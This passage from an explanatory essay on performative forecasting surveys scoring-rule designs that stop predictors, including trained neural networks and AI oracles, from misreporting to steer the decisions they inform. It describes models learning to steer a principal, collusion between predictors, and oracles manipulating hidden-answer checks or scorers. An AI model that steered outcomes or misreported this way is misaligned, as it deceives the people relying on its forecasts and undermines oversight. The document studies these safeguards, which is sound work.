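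Hudson's main theorem concerns a principal who uses forecasts to choose between actions. In the earlier courier example, A has a 50% chance of being on time and B has 25%, but now the firm asks two predictors who both know these figures. For each courier, the firm believes the higher of the two forecasts, and it then uses the courier that looks more likely to be on time.

| Predictor 1 states (A, B) | Predictor 2 states (A, B) | Courier the firm uses | Predictor 1's expected score | Predictor 2's expected score |
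|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | A | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | A | −0.223 | +0.223 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | B | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 25% | B | −0.253 | +0.253 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 60% | B | 0 | 0 |

The proof is about equilibria, which are sets of reports where no predictor can raise its expected score by changing only its own report. In any equilibrium, every predictor expects a score of 0. With two predictors, either one can copy the other's report and get 0, so neither expects less in equilibrium.

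In equilibrium, predictors can't exaggerate an action so much that it looks better than the best action really is. If both give courier B 60%, as in the last row, either can switch to the honest 25%. The firm still believes the other's 60% and uses B, so the honest predictor gains 0.253. Predictors also can't understate the best action. If both give courier A 20%, either can switch to the honest 50%. The firm then uses A, and the honest predictor gains 0.223.

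So in every equilibrium the firm uses the better courier and gets honest forecasts for it. The theorem requires at least two predictors, all of whom know the true probabilities for every action, and a principal who can rank forecasts consistently and judges each action by its most favorable forecast. It holds for any number of outcomes, and the designer doesn't have to specify which outcomes are good. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric rule can achieve this with a single predictor.

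Forecasts for the courier that the firm doesn't use may still be false, within limits. If predictor 1 gives courier B less than about 8%, predictor 2 can get B chosen by stating just over 50% for it, and will be penalized less for its error than predictor 1. This doesn't work if predictor 1's figure for B is between about 8% and 50%. If the firm sometimes tries courier B at random, both predictors have to be honest about B too. Earlier work on single predictors required the principal to give every possible action some chance of being chosen, including disastrous ones. Hudson shows that with two or more predictors, the principal can limit the random trials to actions she would be willing to take.

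Some principals would rather average conflicting forecasts than believe the most favorable one. Hudson proves that averaging works with two predictors if the principal's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition, which expected-utility maximizers meet. With more predictors it can fail. Suppose ten predictors all give courier A 0% and courier B 25%. If one of them instead states 100% for A and 0% for B, the averages move only to 10% and 22.5%, so the firm keeps using B. An earlier version of the paper shows that the result holds again if groups of predictors can act together, because the Hudson scheme lets nine honest predictors profit at the expense of a tenth.

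Hudson also proves that a symmetric rule must have the zero-sum form above if, paired with some decision rule, it leads to the best action and honest forecasts whatever the principal's preferences. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

If the listed actions were vague, the predictors could again influence the outcome. When a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, for example, the predictors can still affect what the diner orders there. The diner can list every dish instead. Even with a thousand dishes, ten comparisons are enough if the diner repeatedly splits the list in half, asks the predictors to compare the halves, and keeps the better one.

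### Training two predictors against each other

Hudson tested the scheme in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialized neural network set the true probability of each outcome for each action. A simulated principal with random preferences read the forecasts and usually chose the action that looked best.

Hudson trained the models on the log score and deliberately left out the stop-gradient. The training program calculated how each change in a forecast would affect both its accuracy and the principal's choice, so the models had an incentive to steer that choice from the start.

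One group trained with no remedy. A second trained each model against a frozen copy of itself that made identical predictions. A third used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different predictions from one model and scored them against each other.

The untreated models became the most accurate about whichever action the principal chose. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, at which point the principal's utility levelled off. Both zero-sum versions improved on both measures of accuracy, and the principal's utility kept rising. Hudson attributes the untreated models' drop in accuracy to a feedback loop. The worse a model's forecast for an action, the more its score gains if the principal avoids that action, so the model learns to steer the principal away from it and has less incentive to improve the forecast.

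In a second experiment, Hudson took models that had already learned to steer and tried to train them to stop. Training against an identical copy did about as well as restoring the stop-gradient on the principal's choice, because identical predictions get identical scores and the difference is 0 whichever action the principal chooses. Training against the dropout variant undid the steering faster, ended with better accuracy and gave the principal more utility. Hudson suspects that small disagreements create an incentive to get the action with the more accurate prediction chosen, which frees models that would otherwise be stuck.

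The results changed little when Hudson switched to the Brier score, averaged the forecasts, used more than two predictors, pretrained the models on historical data or let the principal choose only among actions of above-median utility. The experiment shows that subtracting a rival predictor's score cancels an incentive that the researcher built in. A developer who controls the gradient could remove that incentive directly, so the scheme matters most where developers can't do that, such as in reinforcement learning on live questions or when selecting between whole models.

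### Unequal knowledge, collusion and a simpler design

The theorem depends heavily on both predictors having the same information. Suppose both know that courier A is on time 50% of the time. Courier C is on time only 30% of the time, but the second predictor believes the figure is 60%. If the firm goes by the higher forecast, it uses C, and the better-informed predictor, by forecasting honestly, gets an expected log score 0.184 higher than the second predictor's.

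Averaging the predictors' reports is no safer. Honest reports would average 45% for courier C, so the firm would use A. But the better-informed predictor can report 41% instead of 30%, which raises the average to 50.5%. The firm then uses C, and that predictor expects to gain 0.158. Like the trader with a taxi, it profits by steering the decision towards whatever its rival misjudges.

A lone predictor has an incentive to keep the greenhouse doors locked, but competition between predictors with unequal knowledge can reverse it. Suppose one predictor has a sensor on the doors and the other doesn't. Their standard deviations are 3 and 5 degrees, so the first expects to win by ln(5/3) = 0.511. If it could get the staff to leave the doors open twice as erratically, the second predictor's standard deviation would rise to about 8.5 and the first's expected margin to 1.05. In Hudson's experiment,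 the small differences that dropout produced did no harm, but the paper leaves larger gaps in knowledge to future work.

Collusion is a less obvious threat, because predictors whose scores add up to zero cannot both raise their scores by colluding. Two that agree to understate courier A still expect 0 each, and either could gain 0.223 by breaking the agreement. But each has this incentive only if it treats the other's report as fixed. A model that expects an identical copy to report whatever it reports will expect 0 from every report, honest or not. Predictors may also care about more than their zero-sum scores. If customers compare forecasting firms by ordinary Brier scores, for example, two firms advising the same client would both gain from steering it to the courier that is easier to predict.

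The experiment's principal also had an easy job because it could assign a number to each of eight outcomes. A person choosing between real policies would have to compare two forecasts of everything that might follow. Oesterheld made this point in a discussion of an early version of the scheme, and suggested dividing the work between two predictors instead. One recommends an action, and the principal rewards it in proportion to how well things turn out. The other forecasts the consequences of that action and receives an ordinary proper score. The principal then only has to judge the outcome that happens, and the two predictors don't need the same information.

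Hudson objects to paying by results because it requires the principal to put a value on outcomes, and because some outcomes may change what she values or her ability to report it. Oesterheld granted that the zero-sum scheme handles a wider range of preferences, but thought the extra cases unimportant. The two designs also treat predictability differently. Oesterheld's forecaster doesn't recommend an action, so it can't gain by misdirecting that choice. But it still receives an ordinary proper score, so it has an incentive to make the outcome more predictable wherever it can affect it in some other way.

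## Can the scoring rule be changed so that the incentive disappears?

Under an ordinary proper score, a predictor gains when the event is more certain, because G is higher then. The obvious fix is a rule with a flat G, so that an honest predictor expects the same score however uncertain the event is. A commenter asked for such a rule in 2022, when an early draft of the theory of performative forecasts appeared online.

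No rule that scores a single outcome can have a flat G and still reward honesty. Every report earns an expected score that is a straight line in the true probability q, and G is the upper edge of these lines. If G equals a constant c everywhere, the line for a report of 40% touches c at q = 0.4 and never rises above it, so that line must be flat too. The same holds for every other report between 0 and 1, so any such report earns c whatever happens. The predictor then gains nothing from certainty, but it also loses nothing by stating 5% for an event that it thinks likely. The same problem arises on any part of the range where G is flat. If G is flat between 40% and 60%, for example, a predictor that believes 45% can state 55% without lowering its expected score.

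The curvature of G determines both the penalty for misreporting and the reward for making outcomes more predictable. Under the Brier score, a predictor that believes 70% and states 60% loses 0.01 in expectation. If it can act to move the probability from 70% to either 60% or 80%, with equal chances, its expected score rises from −0.21 to −0.20, also a change of 0.01. For any smooth rule, the loss from a small misstatement and the gain from an equally small step of this kind are both about half of G″ times the square of the step. A designer therefore can't penalize misstatements without also rewarding certainty.

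The commenter guessed that scoring sets of forecasts instead of single ones might remove the incentive, and a version of that idea does work. Other proposals keep the single outcome and change the shape of G, the question, or when the predictor gets a score. Some of these remove the reward for certainty, while others only limit the lying it causes.

### Steeper rules and audits

At the best report, the gap between the forecast and the truth equals the forecast's influence times G′/G″. To keep the gap small everywhere, the designer needs a G whose curvature is large compared with its slope. If G′(p) = e^(Kp), for example, then G″ is always K times G′, and the gap is the influence divided by K. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules to prove that, for yes-or-no events and any known limit on influence, the designer can bring the best report as close to the truth as she likes.

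In the concert example the influence is 0.2, so K = 20 limits the gap to one percentage point. The newspaper then does best by printing 81.25%, which makes the true chance of a sellout 80.25%. Under the Brier score it printed 90%, and the true chance was 82%.

The drawback is that the incentive for accuracy becomes very uneven. With K = 20, a given small misreport lowers the expected score 28 times as much near two-thirds as near one-half, and about 160,000 times as much near 80% as near 20%. Limiting the gap to a tenth of a percentage point requires K = 200, which raises the ratio between two-thirds and one-half to about 300 trillion. Oesterheld and colleagues think it unrealistic to pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. They add that an AI model trained this way might be much worse at predicting probabilities near one-half.

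A different rule doesn't avoid this, because there is a proven lower limit on how unequal the stakes must be. With influence of up to 0.2, a rule that keeps every best report within 0.001 of the truth must penalize the same small misreport at least 160 times as heavily at some probabilities between 25% and 75% as at others in that range. The distance from the truth is the straight-line distance between the reported and true distributions. Halving the tolerance to 0.0005 raises the factor to at least 1.1 million.

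The exponential rule still rewards certainty. Its G increases over the whole range from 0 to 1, so in the bank-run example the predictor would publish a forecast close to 90%, the highest accurate forecast, and cause the run. A designer could make G symmetric, lowest at 50% and rising exponentially on both sides. That rule would value accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% equally, and both far more than an accurate forecast of 60%.

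Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with more than two outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee that the report with the highest expected score has an error below a certain minimum, which depends on the limit on how much a report can influence the outcome. When that limit is small, the minimum error is at least proportional to it.

A contour map helps show why. The distributions over three outcomes can be drawn as points in a triangle, with G as the height of the ground above it. The predictor wants to move the true distribution uphill, and in some worlds it can do so by misreporting along a contour line. The contour's curvature deters it, because a step along a sharply curved contour loses more expected score than a step along a straight one. But a contour of a convex surface can turn through at most one full circle, so a long contour must be nearly straight somewhere. There the predictor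 can climb steeply with a misreport that loses little score. With two outcomes the triangle shrinks to a line, which leaves no contours to step along.

Chan adds a penalty from outside the score. An auditor may catch a forecaster that misreports, with a probability that grows with the gap between its statement and the truth, and then imposes a fine. Combined with a strictly proper rule, the fine reduces the lie but never eliminates it, unless the true probability is 0, 50% or 100%. Suppose the chance of getting caught is the squared gap. Chan's formula for the Brier score then gives these results for the concert:

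| Fine, in units of Brier score | Best figure to print |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 83.75% |
| 10 | 80.6% |
| 100 | 80.06% |

The expected fine, like the divergence, grows with the square of the lie, so some small lie always pays.

Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed salary instead of scoring its forecasts against the outcome. Only the fine depends on what it reports. G is then flat, so the forecaster gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable. It still reports honestly, because the reward for honesty comes from the auditor's knowledge instead of from the outcome.

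The audit is difficult because the auditor needs some independent knowledge of the true probability. Chan concedes that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as an accurate one, and that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. The audit also compares the forecast with what the probability would be if the forecast had no effect. In Chan's election example, a forecaster on a fixed salary would state 80% for the favorite, some supporters would stay at home, and the true chance would be about 69%.

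### Scoring the divergence alone

Only the divergence part of an expected score depends on the forecaster's honesty, so a principal could try to pay for that part and leave out the entropy. But calculating the divergence requires the true distribution, and a principal who knew it wouldn't need a forecast. Boeken and colleagues instead estimate the divergence from repeated observations.

Two observations are enough. Suppose two parcels each have the same chance q of arriving on Friday, independently of each other, and the predictor states one probability p for both. Let y₁ be 1 if the first parcel arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and let y₂ record the second in the same way. The predictor's score is

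−(p − y₁)(p − y₂).

If the predictor states 30%, it scores −0.49 when both parcels arrive, +0.21 when exactly one does and −0.09 when neither does. Because the parcels are independent, the average product of the two forecast errors is the product of their averages, so the expected score is −(p − q)², without the entropy term q(1 − q). An honest predictor expects a score of 0 whether the chance is 30%, 10% or 90%, so it gains nothing by phoning the depot to have both parcels held back.

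The flat-G argument doesn't apply to this rule because each report's expected score is now a curve in q. That score, −(p − q)², reaches its maximum of zero only when q = p, so each report is best at only one probability, yet the best achievable expected score is zero for every q. No correction based on a single outcome could achieve this. To cancel the entropy term in the Brier score, the correction would need an expected value of q(1 − q), but anything computed from one yes-or-no outcome has an expected value that is linear in q.

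Boeken and colleagues prove that any unbiased estimate of the divergence works, whatever its variance. For n draws of a yes-or-no event, they take the squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency f, then subtract f(1 − f)/(n − 1) to correct for sampling noise. They give a similar formula for quantities, based on average distances between the observed values.

Variance still matters to a principal who wants to know whether her predictor is accurate. A predictor that states 40% when the chance is 30% loses only 0.01 per pair of parcels on average, while the standard deviation of the loss on one pair is 0.22. She would need about 1,900 separate pairs for the average loss to be two standard errors above zero. With the formula for many draws, about 350 parcels would be enough.

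The two draws must be independent. If both parcels travel in the same van, y₁ and y₂ are always equal and the score is the Brier score, which rewards certainty. The predictor can also raise its score by making the parcels different. If it sends one by taxi and has the other moved down the queue, their chances are 90% and 10%. It can then state 50% and expect a score of +0.16, higher than it could expect from any honest forecast of two identical parcels. Similarly, a predictor that learns the results early can state 50% whenever exactly one of the two parcels will arrive, and score 0.25.

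This makes the method hard to use for the events that people most want forecast, such as an election or next year's inflation, because each happens only once. A principal could pool similar events, such as elections in several districts, but their probabilities will differ and their outcomes will often move together. A predictor with influence would then have reasons to change both the probabilities and how closely the outcomes move together. Hudson proposes subtracting a rival predictor's score, which also cancels the entropy and needs only one outcome, but the rival must have the same information.

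Divergence scoring also doesn't determine which accurate forecast the predictor chooses. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all earn an expected score of 0, so the predictor has no incentive either to prefer the run or to avoid it.

When no accurate forecast exists, the method can still reward a harmful one. In the intensive-care example, the predictor's divergence penalty is 0.04 if it states 70%, which leaves the patient without extra care, and 0.26 if it states 71%, which triggers the care. The predictor therefore still states 70%.

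### Conditional forecasts

The hospital can avoid that trap by asking for two conditional forecasts, one with extra care and one without, because the report can't change the correct forecast in either case. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, does something similar when it projects temperatures under several emissions scenarios.

Boeken and colleagues work out when conditioning removes the report's influence. They represent each situation with a causal diagram, whose arrows show what can affect what. An accurate conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the forecast can affect the outcome only through the condition. If the forecast can affect the outcome in any other way, they can construct a world that fits the diagram and in which every forecast is wrong.

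For the concert, the condition might be the number of readers who hurry to buy tickets. That works if the forecast affects the chance of a sellout only through those early sales. If a high forecast also persuades a television station to interview the band, the chance of a sellout given early sales still depends on what the newspaper printed. A principal who can't list all the ways a forecast affects the outcome may do better to ask about the near future. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasters who looked ahead too short a time for new public-health measures to have much effect.

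Conditioning fixes the probabilities, but it leaves the entropy in the score, which is why the ferry company's predictor gained by understating the calm route. Divergence scoring removes that gain:

| Stated for the calm route | Route the company uses | Expected Brier score | Expected score on divergence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (honest) | Rough | −0.25 | 0 |
| 80% | Calm | −0.10 | −0.01 |

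The two changes complement each other because conditioning ensures that an accurate forecast exists, and scoring the divergence makes it the best one to give for any action the principal takes. But a lie about an action she doesn't take still doesn't affect the score. In the courier example, a predictor that understates courier A's probability gets a divergence score of 0, the same as an honest one. If the firm also tries courier A at random on one parcel in ten, stating 20% for it instead of 50% worsens the score by 0.009 on average, so honesty is strictly best.

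An older remedy for steering, which Boeken and colleagues compare with theirs, divides each score by the probability that the principal would choose the action she took. Suppose the firm uses courier A 90% of the time and courier B 10% of the time. Scores for A are then multiplied by 1.11 and scores for B by 10. Under the log score, the expected total is −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255 for any mix of the two couriers, so the predictor gains nothing by changing the mix. This method needs only one outcome at a time, but the principal must take every action some of the time and must know the probability of each. It also still fully rewards the predictor for making either courier's deliveries more certain.

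Conditional forecasts also make learning easier. A model that doesn't account for its own influence may need many rounds of retraining before its forecasts settle. Boeken and colleagues prove that one round of fitting to data is enough if the condition blocks the forecast's influence and every action keeps occurring.

### Paying for what the principal wants

A principal can keep the reward for certainty but try to ensure that it never gives forecasters a reason to bring about bad outcomes. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, call such mechanisms principal-aligned and characterize all the proper scoring rules of this kind.

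Suppose the principal wants a yes-or-no event to happen. A predictor that has stated p gains or loses G′(p) for each unit by which the event's probability rises, so it never has a reason to prevent the event if G never falls as p increases. The Brier score with an extra point for the event meets this condition, because its G is p². The plain Brier and log scores don't, because their G falls as p rises toward 50%.

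Alignment gets expensive when many people forecast. In a market scoring rule, the intermediate scores cancel, so extra traders don't add to the total payment. But a trader who lowers the estimate for a product launch from 90% to 60% gains 0.45 under the Brier score if the launch fails, and loses 0.15 if it succeeds. An aligned mechanism can't let a trader profit from the failure. Shi and colleagues show that with n participants, such a mechanism must in the worst case pay on the order of n times as much as one that isn't aligned. This is probably because each participant needs a separate stake in success, so one person's loss can no longer fund another's gain. A similar result holds when the principal's preferences are uncertain or when participants can take only certain actions.

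Oesterheld and Conitzer reach a related conclusion for an expert who recommends an action. They prove that a rule that secures the best recommendation can strictly reward accuracy only about the expected value of the outcome. Every such rule amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project.

Suppose a project earns y, measured in hundreds of euros, and the firm sells shares at a rising price, so that m shares cost m²/2 in total. Each share pays y. An expert who expects the project to earn 0.5 buys half a share, because any more would cost more than it is worth. The purchase reveals the expert's estimate, and a better project makes the expert richer:

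| Plan | Expected earnings | Shares bought | Expert's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to earn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certain to earn 50 euros | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Even chances of 0 and 100 euros | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Certain to earn 60 euros | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.180 |

Under a plain Brier score, all three certain plans would earn the expert the best possible score. Under the changed rule, the certain failure earns it nothing. The two plans that average 50 euros pay the expert the same, so it doesn't mind whether the firm takes the risky one or the safe one. The drawback is that the firm learns only the average.

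The expert still has some incentive to resolve uncertainty early. If it could learn the result of the risky plan before buying, it would buy one share or none, and its expected profit would double to 0.25. Giving the expert a fixed number of free shares would remove this incentive too, but then it would earn the same whatever it forecast. With several experts, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn against letting anyone sell shares short. Short sellers could profit from failure in the same way as the trader who lowers the market's estimate.

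Boeken and colleagues get around the limit for principals who know that their options differ clearly. Suppose the firm values a punctual parcel at 1 and a late one at 0, and knows that any two couriers' chances differ by more than 0.2. It can pay the predictor 1 for a punctual parcel plus 0.2 times an ordinary strictly proper score that runs from 0 to 1. With a Brier score on that scale, an honest predictor earns 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 with courier A. If it steers the firm to courier B, it earns 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125 = 0.4125. The payment still rewards certainty, but too little to outweigh the difference between the couriers, and the predictor does best to forecast the chosen courier exactly.

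All of these rules require the principal to decide beforehand what she wants. They are therefore more suitable for a firm that wants its parcels delivered than for a statistics office that only wants to know what will happen.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

The original guarantee of honesty holds only if the predictor can't affect the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, restore that condition for an oracle whose only action is to answer questions. Their system occasionally, at random, hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the outcome, scores the answer with a proper rule and rewards the oracle. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets a reward of 0. They call this a counterfactual oracle.

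The oracle can be rewarded only for hidden answers, so it does best to forecast what will happen if nobody reads its answer. An unread answer can't change that probability. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this with a diagram of two worlds, the actual one and a copy in which the answer goes unread. The answer affects the actual world, but the oracle's reward depends only on the copy.

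Suppose a concert has a 74% chance of selling out if the newspaper prints no forecast. The oracle states 74%, although 90% would earn the best Brier score if people read the forecast. But printing 74% raises the true chance to 78.8%, so the published forecast is slightly too low.

Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this error with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people saw it, a company's profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a prediction of 6. In training, the error on unseen predictions fell to zero, but the error on seen ones didn't. The formula implies that a seen prediction ends up wrong by 30% of the profit the company would have made if nobody had seen it. For these companies, the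 average squared error is about 19.

When a forecast serves as a warning, the reader wants this kind of error. In the Covid-19 example, if the government gets no forecast, it does nothing and the wave comes. The counterfactual oracle therefore forecasts a wave with certainty, the government imposes social distancing, and there is no wave. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the general point that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. In the intensive-care unit, the oracle would state a 90% chance of dying without extra care, and the patient would get that care.

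However, hiding answers can endanger patients and slow learning. If the unit hides one forecast in a hundred and gives no extra care in those cases, one such patient in a hundred faces a 90% chance of dying instead of 20%. At that rate, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to get feedback on 1,000 answers. The online discussion *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* raises this slow learning as a practical objection. It also warns that the zero rewards for published answers could mislead a learning algorithm, and one participant suggests skipping the update in those cases. Developers could also train the model on historical data first. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids hiding real answers by having the system model the unread case in its planning, but the forecast then depends on how good that model is.

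The scoring has to work without a person looking at the answer, which restricts the questions people can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is useful only if somebody still tests the treatment whenever the system hides the answer. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after the system hides the first one's answer, because the first oracle could foresee this and would then forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

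The oracle must also be unable to influence the random choice. Under the log score, a hidden answer earns less than 0 and a published one earns 0, so an oracle that could affect the choice would try to get its answers published. An oracle that could not affect the choice but could tell when people would read its answer would have no reason to be accurate in those cases.

The design removes one way to make outcomes more certain, but a hidden answer still scores higher when the outcome is less uncertain, so a predictor with friends at the depot would still phone them. A predictor that cares about future questions could also use its published answers to make the world more predictable, then benefit the next time the system hid an answer. Participants in the discussion say the design's biggest assumption is that the oracle cares only about its reward on the current question. Armstrong and O'Rourke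 shut the oracle down before anyone reads a published answer, and they end the episode after a hidden answer once the oracle has its reward. But shutting a system down doesn't by itself determine what it cares about. Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume that the oracle can't manipulate the automated scorer. One critic objects that relying on the scorer moves the problem from the people to the machine, and that nobody can check the hidden answers for signs of trouble.

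| Change | Does certainty still pay? | Effect on honesty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper rule | Yes | Nearly accurate reports for two outcomes, but not for three | Stakes that differ enormously between probabilities |
| Score the divergence alone | No | Accurate reports are best, if any exist | At least two independent draws of the same event |
| Conditional forecasts | Yes | An accurate answer exists, but an ordinary rule may not reward it | A condition that captures every effect of the forecast |
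| Principal-aligned rule | Yes, but not by making the result worse for the principal | Best recommendation and an accurate expected value | A principal who knows in advance what she wants |
| Score only unread forecasts | Yes, but the current answer can't bring it about | Accurate about a world in which nobody reads the forecast | Hidden answers and a predictor that cares only about the current question |
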